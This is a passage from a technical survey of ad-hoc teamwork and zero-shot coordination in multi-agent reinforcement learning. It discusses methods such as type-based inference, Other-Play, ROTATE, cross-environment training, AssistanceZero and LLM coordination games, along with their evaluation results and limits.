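| The partner's last action | Not tested | 47.6 |
| The whole pattern in advance | Not tested | 50 |

Random play scores 10. An ideal agent with reward feedback tries the five levers in turn for each of the three places in the pattern. It misses twice on average before it finds the right lever, so it loses six points over the three places. The best network scored about eight points less than this ideal agent. The network that received only the reward did much worse. Charakorn and colleagues explain that knowing the previous action makes it easier to tell which lever earned the reward.

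The two networks without reward did worse than random play, probably because they had learned a fixed routine suited to their training partners. Random play averages 10 with every partner, but the network with neither input averaged between 3.21 and 17.00 depending on the partner, as one would expect if its routine fit some patterns better than others. According to the researchers' poster on the same experiments, only the networks with reward became more likely to match their partner as the game went on.

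### What the lever game hides

Charakorn and colleagues conclude that reward is necessary for cooperative skills to emerge, because the agent has to know whether its strategy suits its partner. But an agent that could see the partner's lever after each pull would know the whole pattern after three steps, without any reward feedback. It would earn 0.6 points on average from its first three guesses and match its partner on the other 47 pulls, for a total of 47.6. This is more than the 44 available from reward, because seeing the lever shows the partner's choice at once, while a reward of zero rules out only one lever.

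In the experiment, the agent could not see the partner's lever. The full paper, *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), specifies that each player observes only the current timestep. The reward is therefore the only thing the agent observes that depends on the partner's pattern. Without reward, every partner would produce the same history, so no network could adapt. This makes reward necessary in this game, but the result does not show that it is necessary for cooperating with unfamiliar partners in general.

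Charakorn and colleagues also tested a game with messages. A speaker sees which of five landmarks carries the reward and sends one of five signals, and the listener then picks a landmark. Each speaker has its own code, so the listener doesn't know at first what a signal means. The network with both inputs scored 34.4 as the listener. The listener again needs the reward, because it has no other way to check whether it understood the signal.

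A small change to such a game makes reward feedback unnecessary. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with an action from A to D. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or passes for zero points. Because he learns the true number after each round, he can work out Alice's code by noting which action went with which number, even if he never sees his score.

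### New partners halfway through

Charakorn and colleagues also replaced the partner every 50 steps, although the network had trained with only one partner per episode. The network adapted to each new partner, but more slowly than to the first. They suggest this is because training prepared it to adapt only once. They report the slowdown in both games, whereas the full paper reports it only in the speaker-listener game. The full paper's lever game used longer patterns of five pulls and 60 unseen partners, and the best network scored 35.03.

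The network did better with new partners as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 20. When the researchers chose training partners so that some lever patterns were common and others never appeared, the score with new partners dropped significantly, even though the training score stayed the same.

### Recognising a familiar type

If an agent can observe its partner, it can compare the partner's behaviour with a set of known types. Mirsky and colleagues call this the type-based approach. Each type is a model of how a partner chooses its actions, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each type. The types can come from an expert, recorded behaviour or RL. In one case, researchers collected them from programs that many students had written for an assignment.

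Suppose that an agent can see which levers its partner pulls and knows that the partner is one of two types. One type repeats 1, 4, 5 and the other repeats 1, 2, 3. Both pull the intended lever 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If the partner pulls lever 1 first, the agent learns nothing about its type, because both types start with that lever. If the partner then pulls lever 4, which the first type is sixteen times as likely to do, the probability that it is the first type rises from 50% to 94%. The agent has received no reward, but it needs to know that the aim is to match levers.

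The method has trouble with partners outside its library, because the agent can become confident in a type that fits poorly if the other type fits worse. If such a partner repeated levers 1, 4, 2, the agent would become almost certain that it had met the first type, because every pull of lever 4 favours that type and lever 2 is equally unlikely under both types at that point in the pattern. The agent would then miss the pull of lever 2 nearly every time.

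A partner who changes type causes a different problem. After five pulls that each favour the first type by sixteen to one, the odds are about a million to one, and the agent needs five equally strong pulls favouring the second type to return to even odds. Mirsky and colleagues describe a remedy in which beliefs drift back towards their starting values. If the agent moves its probabilities 10% of the way back to even after each step, neither type's probability falls below 5%, and a single pull of that strength can raise it from 5% to about 46%.

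The **PLASTIC** framework builds its library from earlier interactions. *Making Friends in the Dark* describes it as updating its beliefs from teammates' observed actions, then using a policy trained in advance for the most likely team. Mirsky and colleagues describe a variant, PLASTIC-Policy, that updates its beliefs from changes in the state instead. For each known team, it finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and checks what happened next. The closer this is to what has just happened, the more likely it considers that team. Another variant, PLASTIC-Model, can adjust its old models to a new teammate instead of having to choose one unchanged.

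### Working with a teammate in the dark

*Making Friends in the Dark* presents ATPO, a method for an agent that receives no reward and sees neither its teammates' actions nor the full state. The agent has a library containing a model of each of the $K$ possible combinations of task and teammates, along with a precomputed solution for each model. It must therefore have the reward functions beforehand.

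While it acts, ATPO keeps a belief $p_t(m_k)$ about which model is correct and, for each model, a belief $b_{k,t}$ about the hidden state. After taking action $a_t$ and receiving observation $z_{t+1}$, it updates its belief about the models:

$$p_{t+1}(m_k) \propto p_t(m_k) \sum_{x,y} b_{k,t}(x)\, P_k(y \mid x,a_t)\, O_k(z_{t+1} \mid y,a_t).$$

The sum is the probability of the new observation under model $k$, taken over every state $x$ the agent might have been in and every state $y$ it might have reached. $P_k$ includes the teammates' behaviour, and $O_k$ gives the probability of each observation. Suppose the agent considers two models equally likely, and the chance of finding a teammate in the next cell is 60% under the first and 10% under the second. Finding a teammate there raises the agent's belief in the first model to 86%. The agent then chooses its action by weighting each model's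 solution by its belief in that model.

The tests of ATPO covered 70 models from 11 kinds of problem. The correct model became the most likely after five steps on average, and its probability reached about 90% after twenty. On a scale from 0% for random actions to 100% for an agent that knew everything, ATPO scored between 84% and almost 100%.

These percentages overstate how much the agent gained by identifying its teammate. A comparison agent picked a solution from the same library at random at each step. In a grid where only the task varied, it averaged 39.9 points to ATPO's 86.5, so knowing the task helped a great deal. In two of the problems, only the teammate varied. In one, a prey-chasing problem, ATPO scored 86.4 and the random agent 81.3. In the other, a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, ATPO scored 25.3 and the random agent 27.9. Results varied widely between the 32 trials,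 so neither difference is strong evidence that one agent was better.

The tests also drew every task and teammate from ATPO's own library, so the agent only had to identify which known combination it faced. Building the library can be slow. In the largest problem, solving a single model took almost twelve hours on average.

### Learning to read a partner from one's own position

A learned representation can replace the list of types. LIAM, by Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, works even when the agent can see little of its partner. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's own observations and past actions into a vector $z_t$. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct from this vector what the partner is seeing and doing. The two networks learn by minimising

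$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert \hat{o}(z_t)-o_t^{-1}\rVert^2-\log \hat{\pi}(a_t^{-1}\mid z_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $o_t^{-1}$ and $a_t^{-1}$ are the partner's observation and action, and $\hat{o}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ are the decoder's predictions. Training therefore requires full records of the partner, but at test time the decoder is no longer needed and the agent uses only its own information. A separate RL process, which does use rewards, trains the policy that acts on $z_t$.

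Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, training it with ten fixed partner policies in each. It generally got higher returns than the same RL algorithm without a partner model, and in some cases came close to an agent that could see the partner's observations and actions during play. Both comparisons use partners from training, so they show how well LIAM recognises familiar partners from limited information. LIAM would not help in Charakorn and colleagues' lever game, because nothing in the agent's own observations depends on the partner's lever.

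MeLIBA, by Zintgraf and colleagues, learns a representation of the partner that separates its permanent character from its changing mental state. It does this in games where the agent can see the full state. Its policy takes the agent's current estimate of the partner's type as input, and Mirsky and colleagues describe it as learning to choose actions that reveal more about the partner. For example, a robot might leave both the sink and the chopping board free for a moment to see which one its partner goes to. This makes sense only if the information is worth more than the delay.

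### Choosing a specialist

An agent that trains with many partners may settle on a compromise that works fairly well with all of them instead of adapting to each. Ni and colleagues try to prevent this with TBS, a method that trains a separate policy for each group of similar partners. To measure how similar two trained pairs are, TBS divides their combined score after swapping partners by their usual combined score. If each pair normally scores 100 and the two mixed pairs score 80 and 60, the similarity is 140/200, or 0.7.

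TBS chooses a policy during play using networks that predict the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion. Ni and colleagues therefore call it "theory of mind", a term for reasoning about what others want and believe. One network was trained on all the partners, and each of the others on a single group. TBS picks the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network over the recent history, and uses that group's policy. At the start of a game, it has no history, so it picks a policy at random.

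TBS does not retrain or receive reward at test time, but beforehand it needs a pool of partners, rewards for training the policies, and labels for the partners' intentions. Ni and colleagues call this zero-shot coordination because the agent does no further learning. Mirsky and colleagues' definition of the term would exclude TBS because the agent adapts during play.

Ni and colleagues tested TBS in *Overcooked* with ten unseen partners in seven kitchens. In six kitchens with the full state visible, and in all seven with only part of it visible, TBS matched or beat a single policy trained with the whole pool of partners. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew with the size of the pool. But the unseen partners were trained by the same algorithm as the familiar ones, with different randomly altered rewards, so the results are weak evidence of how TBS would perform with other kinds of partners,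 such as people.

### Unwilling or unable

A person who leaves a heavy box for the robot may prefer not to carry it or may be unable to. A preference may change by the next job, but an inability will probably still be there. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate what a partner can do, so that the agent can use the estimate in other tasks.

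Their method, CE-CM, represents the partner by a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each capability. After a task, it draws 500 possible lists and uses a planner to simulate how the task would have gone with each. It keeps the lists whose simulated results are close to what happened, and marks a capability as present if it appears in more than half of them. It then uses these estimates to plan the next task. CE-CM needs no training partners, but it must be given the goal, the reward function and how each capability affects the task. It also assumes that the partner can correct the robot when their plans conflict, and these corrections are also a source of feedback.

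In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, CE-CM made almost no errors after five tasks. With a partner of limited ability, corrections to the robot's actions fell from about 75% to below 5%. In *Overcooked*, CE-CM assigned fewer impossible actions to its partner, but corrections hardly fell for two of the three types of partner. Several plans could work equally well, so knowing the partner's capabilities did not reveal which plan it would follow.

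Fifteen people then played 225 episodes of *Overcooked* with restrictions on what they could do. They rarely followed the planner's single predicted route, so Tisnikar and colleagues tested a second version that compares each possible list with up to 50 different routes. The share of capabilities wrongly estimated fell from 0.46–0.75 to 0.27–0.39, depending on the restrictions.

This is a large improvement but still a weak result. In some episodes, the players could not handle any of the three vegetables, and in others they could not deliver dishes or use either of the two plates. Either way, three of the ten capabilities were missing, so assuming that the players could do everything would give an error of 0.30. The improved method's errors were only slightly lower, at 0.29 and 0.27. The method analysed recordings, so the study does not show whether people would have found it a better partner.

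| Method | What it needs before play | What it uses during play |
|---|---|---|
| Charakorn and colleagues' best network | Training partners and rewards | Reward and its own actions |
| PLASTIC | Records or models of earlier teammates | Teammates' actions or changes in the state |
| ATPO | A solved model for each combination of task and teammates | Partial observations and its own actions |
| LIAM | Rewards and full records of training partners | Its own observations and actions |
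| MeLIBA | Training partners and rewards | The full state and the partner's behaviour |
| TBS | Training partners, rewards and labelled intentions | Observations of the partner's behaviour |
| CE-CM | The goal, the reward function and a model of capabilities | Changes in the state, in tasks where the partner can correct it |

### When only the partner knows the goal

A partner who knows the goal can reveal it by working towards it. Suppose someone knows which of two levers gives a point and pulls that lever 90% of the time. An agent that watches one pull and copies it ten times earns 9 points on average, compared with 5 without seeing the pull. This is consistent with the argument about hidden rewards, because the partner behaves differently in the two tasks and so their histories differ. But the agent has to know how the partner's behaviour depends on the goal. If the partner pulls the left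 lever out of habit, whichever lever gives the point, copying earns only 5 on average.

An assistance game describes this situation formally. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. Only the human knows the parameters $\theta$, which specify the goal. The human acts according to a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s,\theta)$, while the assistant chooses its actions from the history of states and both players' actions. Since $\theta$ affects this history through the human's choices, Bayes' rule gives

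$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \propto p(\theta \mid s_1) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi_H(a_k^H \mid s_k,\theta).$$

Each human action is evidence about the reward, but the assistant needs a model of the human's policy $\pi_H$ to interpret it. If that policy is fixed, finding the best response means solving a POMDP in which the goal is part of the hidden state.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that earlier studies had used about ten or fewer possible goals. They built a game based on *Minecraft* in which a human and an assistant build a house together and only the human knows the design. The game has about $10^{400}$ possible designs and more than 20,000 possible actions. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the design and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it. The assistant trains with these rewards, but during play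 it sees only the building and both players' actions.

Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) could build a house when they knew the design but struggled to help when they didn't. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the design usually places blocks in the wrong position and loses points, so it learns to do almost nothing. Its reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it harder to determine whether the assistant's own actions helped.

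AssistanceZero separates learning to predict from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a board-game algorithm that uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The extended network also predicts the human's next actions and the rewards, so the assistant can use the search to plan for a goal it does not know. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on 1,000 episodes with new houses and a simulated human trained by imitation.

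| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human completed more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The assistant did equally well without search at test time, so search mattered mainly in training. However, the assistant had trained with the same simulated human, so the test covered new goals but not a new partner.

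Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with real people, who took significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls of a house too high, and when the player removed one block, the assistant removed the others above the right height. It could generalise from a single action only because it interpreted the removal as a correction to the height of the walls. If the player had been making a window, the same response would have damaged the house.

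## Preparing for partners never met in training

An agent can adapt to a partner only if it has enough time and information. The learner in Charakorn and colleagues' lever game had 50 pulls to work out its partner's pattern, but two self-driving cars from different companies that meet in a narrow street may have to coordinate on the first attempt. Their designers can instead prepare a policy that works with as many partners as possible.

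### Ten levers and one pull

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for any of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent usually trains for such a game by self-play, which means practising with a copy of itself. A lever is worth its reward multiplied by the probability that the copy pulls it too. Suppose both copies start by pulling each lever 10% of the time, and random variation in training raises lever 3 to 12% and lowers each of the others to about 9.8%. Lever 3 is now worth 0.12, the other eight full-reward levers 0.098 each, and the tenth lever 0.088. Training therefore makes both copies more likely to pull lever 3, which makes it worth even more, until they always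 pull it and earn a reward of 1.

Another training run may settle on lever 7. The choice is a convention, and it works only if both agents make it. Two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play gives them no reason to, because an agent can always get 1 with its own copy. Researchers look for such conventions by checking whether an agent scores lower in cross-play, where it plays with agents from other runs, than it does with its training partner.

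An agent that always pulls the tenth lever needs no reward feedback at test time. It knows the game's rewards from training, and nothing it could learn about its partner would change its choice. Other zero-shot policies can react to what a partner does, but they also learn those reactions in training. The tenth-lever agent can't adapt to a partner who chooses differently, so if it meets a person who always pulls lever 3, it earns no reward, even over a hundred pulls.

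### Practising with a relabelled copy

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes arbitrary conventions fail during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the dynamics and rewards unchanged. Swapping levers 3 and 7 is a symmetry, but swapping lever 3 and the tenth lever is not, because their rewards differ. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $J$ the expected return of a pair of policies, Other-Play looks for

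$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

The agent plays with a copy of itself whose lever labels are randomly shuffled. If it always pulls lever 3, its copy pulls each of the nine full-reward levers equally often, and the pair earns 0.11 on average. If it pulls the tenth lever, so does the copy, and they earn 0.9. In practice, each player receives its own random relabelling at the start of every training episode.

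Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of training methods earns more reward. The proof assumes that labels have no shared meaning and that the designers know all the symmetries. It does not cover partners trained in some other way.

Even two agents trained with Other-Play can fail to coordinate. Suppose they choose between two identical levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match by luck the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan always succeeds. The plans score equally under Other-Play, so separate training runs may learn different ones, and an agent that repeats will then never match one that switches. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that Other-Play is suboptimal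 in a two-stage lever game unless all its runs settle on equivalent policies, and adds a tie-breaking rule.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colour or rank and try to play each colour's cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so the researchers used colour permutations as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each method, varying the random seed and the network's design.

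| Training method | Score with training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play helped substantially and barely reduced performance in self-play. But training the agents to predict whether a card was playable, without using symmetry, helped even more than Other-Play alone. Shuffling the colours also does not eliminate every convention. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that does not depend on which colour is named.

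Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play bot. On the same decks, the Other-Play bot did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in three. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and Hu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

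### A population of stand-ins

Partners also differ in ways that no symmetry captures, such as skill and speed. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, trains an agent with a collection of training partners. As Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) explain in *OvercookedV2*, the designer first trains several self-play agents and keeps copies from earlier in their training. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole collection. The self-play agents develop different conventions because they have different random seeds, which set their initial weights and exploration. The earlier copies provide less skilled partners.

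Training with a population of self-play agents would not solve the ten-lever game, because those agents pull only the full-reward levers and the tenth lever earns nothing with any of them. Hu and colleagues also tried training with a population in Hanabi and got poor cross-play scores.

A population of training partners is more useful when the agent can see what its partner is doing. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, use a grid game in which two players must go to different green squares, one up and one down. In self-play, each player learns to go to the same square every time. An agent trained with some partners that go up and others that go down can learn to go to whichever square its partner does not.

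How well the agent is prepared depends on which partners it trains with. Some methods therefore reward the training partners for behaving differently from one another, but not every difference changes the agent's best response. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which two agents each take one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. A partner who takes the first object 90% of the time behaves differently from one who takes it 60% of the time, but the best response to both is to take the second object.

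The smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every partner is called a minimum coverage set. In this game the set contains two policies, "take the first" and "take the second", even though there are infinitely many possible partners. A designer who knew the set could train with one partner for each policy in it. Wang and colleagues list work on coverage sets among methods that look for partners requiring different best responses. These methods reward stand-in partners for doing well with their own teammates and badly with members of other teams.

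Even if the population covers every best response, a single agent may not always be able to use the right one. In the two-object task, the agent has to choose before it sees anything. If it chooses at random, it succeeds half the time, whether its partner always takes the first object or always takes the second. A bigger population would not improve on this.

### Partners that expose a weakness

ROTATE generates new partners as the agent improves. It measures the agent's regret with a partner $\pi_p$ as

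$$V(\pi_p, \mathrm{BR}(\pi_p)) - V(\pi_p, \pi_{\text{agent}}),$$

where $V$ is the expected return and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi_p)$ is a best response to the partner. In each round, ROTATE trains a partner with which the agent has high regret, adds it to the collection of earlier ones, and trains the agent with partners drawn at random from the collection.

Searching only for high regret can produce partners that are bad at the game. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the team earns 5 if the partner plays X, whatever the agent does. If the partner plays Y, the team earns 1 or 0 depending on the agent's action. If the agent always takes the action that earns 0 with Y, its regret is 1 with Y and 0 with X. The search therefore picks Y, even though Y earns less than X with every possible teammate.

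ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for what it can earn with its best response, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. In the example, Y scores $1 + \lambda$ and X scores $5\lambda$, so any weight above 0.25 makes X the better choice. For the simplest version of this objective, Wang and colleagues prove that the partner's return with its best response is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}R_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}R_{\min},$$

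where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return any partner can reach with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest return any partner can get with the current agent. With $\lambda = 1$, this is 2.5 in the example. The theorem guarantees that training partners are reasonably competent, but not how well the agent will do with partners it meets later.

A partner can still be competent with its best response and useless with anyone else. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a corridor kitchen that stops for good if someone comes too close. Its ideal teammate never triggers the stop because it keeps away. ROTATE discourages such behaviour by also measuring competence and regret from situations that arise in play with the agent being trained. In a small test game, the last partner ROTATE generated almost never chose the "sabotage" action. A partner trained on regret measured only from the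 start of the game was almost certain to choose it in more than a third of the 341 possible situations.

Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, on five *Overcooked* kitchens and an apple-collecting game. For each task, they used 9 to 13 test partners drawn from self-play, hand-written programs, and a method that seeks diverse partners. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. On the other, a kitchen where each cook can make complete dishes alone, the best method was one that trains with partners who try to minimise the team's score.

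### One partner and many kitchens

Jha and colleagues vary the task instead of the partner. In Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a different environment each time. The idea is that a routine such as "walk to the third cell from the left" stops working when the kitchen changes, so the agent has to learn how the task works.

In the game with the two green squares, CEC agents trained on random positions of the players and goals, then played with agents from other runs on an arrangement they had never seen. They scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 of an ideal partner, and beat both self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained on that arrangement. But CEC's objective, unlike Other-Play's, does not penalise a convention such as "red always takes the upper square", which would work in every arrangement as long as both agents followed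 it. CEC's success with new partners is therefore an experimental finding that the method's design does not guarantee.

For *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They kept five well-known kitchens out of CEC's training and trained every method for three billion steps. In cross-play in those five, CEC scored higher on average than agents trained in them. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, a leading method that adds randomness to the training partner's actions, scored zero. Training CEC further in a single kitchen improved its cross-play there but made it worse in new ones.

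Eighty people then played in two of the hardest kitchens, forty in each. CEC, the only one of the three methods new to these kitchens, scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. The players rated CEC as more enjoyable to work with and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned to get out of people's way, which can cost points. If the players' experience counts as well as the score, CEC may have been the better partner.

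### Unfamiliar situations and conflicting conventions

Two agents can have a low cross-play score even when their conventions are compatible. Gessler and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can name the animal by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. But a Bob trained in self-play sees only the bulbs lit by his training partner's preferred buttons, and fails with an Alice who prefers others. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random plays perfectly whichever buttons his new partner prefers.

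To see whether something similar happens in *Overcooked*, the researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten whose training episodes started from a wider range of situations. They collected these situations by repeatedly pairing the agents and saving every tenth state of their games. No agent trained with an agent from another run. The table gives the agents' average scores with their own training partners and with partners from other runs.

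| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner | Ordinary: other runs | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent coordination failure comes from unfamiliar states. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it shrank only from 118 to 71, so other causes may matter there. The ten agents shared a set of starting states, including some from games with the partners they would later meet. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but companies that train their agents separately couldn't share states this way. In the first two kitchens,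 ordinary self-play was already enough, so a good cross-play score there is little evidence for any special method.

*OvercookedV2* is a harder version of the game. Cooks see only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see the recipe. In one layout, that cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with others. Varied starting states raised the cross-play score to −17, Other-Play to 4 and Fictitious Co-Play to 46.

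Another pair of layouts has no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. A fixed signalling code can't work with every stranger, so the cooks have to agree on one as they play. The best cross-play scores were only 6 and 23, both from Fictitious Co-Play. Preparing a policy in advance does not remove the need for feedback here, because the cooks still have to learn from whether a delivery earned the reward, much as in Charakorn and colleagues' speaker-listener game.

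### How new is a new partner?

Most cross-play experiments use partners that differ from the agent only in their random seed. In practice, companies would write their own code, and small differences in code can change what an agent learns. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for Other-Play. They made 22 versions of the same algorithm, varying the network design, learning-rate schedule and other technical details, and used each version to train eight agents on Yokai, a cooperative game.

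The researchers left out eleven versions that played too poorly in self-play. Among the other eleven, agents scored 4.89 on average with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94). Wolski and colleagues conclude that testing across seeds was a reasonable substitute for testing across implementations in this case. They note that they studied only one game, one underlying algorithm and one zero-shot method. A single team also wrote all the versions, so the study does not show what would happen if separate teams each interpreted a description of Other-Play.

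Partners trained with a different algorithm can be a much harder test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with self-play partners, probably because it had trained with similar ones. Testing it only with self-play agents would have overstated its ability. Jha and colleagues point out a related risk, that all seeds of an algorithm may happen to adopt the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. The agents would then do well in cross-play even though they couldn't cope with a partner who walks the other way.

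Agents can perform differently with people than with simulated partners. The self-play bot in Hu and colleagues' human test scored 20.99 in cross-play with bots that differed only in seed, but 9.15 with people. CEC scored higher than E3T in simulation but lower with human partners. The simulated comparison covered five kitchens and the human one only two, which may explain some of the reversal.

Language models also differ from agents trained in self-play in that they can play a game from a description, without practising. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show him the animal. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. If Bob is equally likely to read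 the light correctly or incorrectly, signalling earns 0 on average and showing the animal earns 5.

Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and both described their choice as natural. GPT-5.2 spent points to show the animal in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. Stronger models were not reliably better. Two smaller models chose the safe option, while among newer ones, GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. All the models consistently took the safe 5 points when Hayler and colleagues gave them the same written principles for coordination. Like Other-Play, this approach requires developers to agree on something in advance, though not on a convention for the particular game.

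### Whose skill improved?

Even a rising team score in training may not mean that the agent is becoming a better partner. Luo and Li examine this for DiscoRL, the learned rule that turns experience into weight updates, in a preprint from November 2026. They train two agents together and save each one before and after training. Let $F_0$ and $F_T$ be the agent of interest before and after, and $P_0$ and $P_T$ its partner. Evaluating all four combinations splits the team's gain into three parts:

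$$J_{11}-J_{00} = (J_{10}-J_{00}) + (J_{01}-J_{00}) + (J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00}).$$

Here $J_{00}$ is the score when neither the agent nor the partner has trained, $J_{10}$ when only the agent has, $J_{01}$ when only the partner has, and $J_{11}$ when both have. The three parts are the gain from training the agent alone, the gain from training the partner alone, and the effect that appears only when the two trained agents play together.

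In a navigation task with about 131,000 training steps, the team's score rose by 1.066. But when paired with its partner as it was before training, the trained agent scored 0.119 less than it had before training. The partner's improvement and the fit between the two agents therefore accounted for 1.185 points, more than the whole gain. With ten other partners, the agent's average score fell by 0.036, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

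The loss of 0.119 may not mean that the agent became less skilled, because the original partner was untrained, and an agent that has learned to rely on a competent partner may do worse with an incompetent one. The result with the ten other partners is better evidence, and it suggests that the agent had gained little that it could use elsewhere. With eight times as much training, its average score with these partners rose by 1.38, compared with 1.25 for multi-agent PPO, a standard method. But it completed the task with them only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for multi-agent PPO, so which method looks better depends on the measure.

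In *Overcooked*, multi-agent PPO scored 18.49 with its own partner and 2.99 with ten held-out partners. DiscoRL scored 9.96 with the held-out partners. Luo and Li describe their findings as "laws", a strong claim for a single new preprint that other researchers have not yet reproduced. The partner swap is a useful check because anyone who saves copies of both agents before and after training can repeat it.

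Testing an agent with held-out partners avoids mistaking a partner's improvement for the agent's own, but it does not guarantee a minimum score with a new partner. An agent that scores 97 with twelve partners and 0 with a thirteenth still averages about 90, and the next partner it meets may be like the thirteenth. The test partners also usually aren't a random sample of those the agent will meet, so a high average describes only how it did with the partners the researchers picked. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose theirs for variety and removed candidates that added none.

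## Guarantees for unseen tasks

A robot manufacturer can learn about kitchens it has not seen by sampling kitchens at random from the homes it will serve. Ordinary training does not use this information, because it aims only for a high average score. A policy that scores 1 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.95 on every task, but the first gives one customer in twenty a robot that never works. A proof about unseen tasks therefore has to cover how often the policy fails, or how badly.

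### When every sampled kitchen passes

Suppose the manufacturer draws 250 kitchens and knows the robot's exact performance in each, and the robot reaches the required level in all of them. It may still fail in other kitchens. If it failed in 1% of all kitchens, the chance of drawing 250 without a failure would be $0.99^{250}$, or about 8%, so the manufacturer can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. If it failed in 5%, the chance would be about 3 in a million.

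To be 99% confident, the manufacturer looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only $\delta = 0.01$. With $n$ sampled kitchens, this rate is

$$1 - \delta^{1/n} = 1 - 0.01^{1/250} \approx 0.018.$$

The robot therefore fails in at most 1.8% of kitchens, with 99% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would only increase this bound to 2.7%, but halving the bound would take about twice as many kitchens. The formula does not include the number of states or the size of the neural network, so a complicated task needs no more samples than a simple one.

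### From test runs to a certificate

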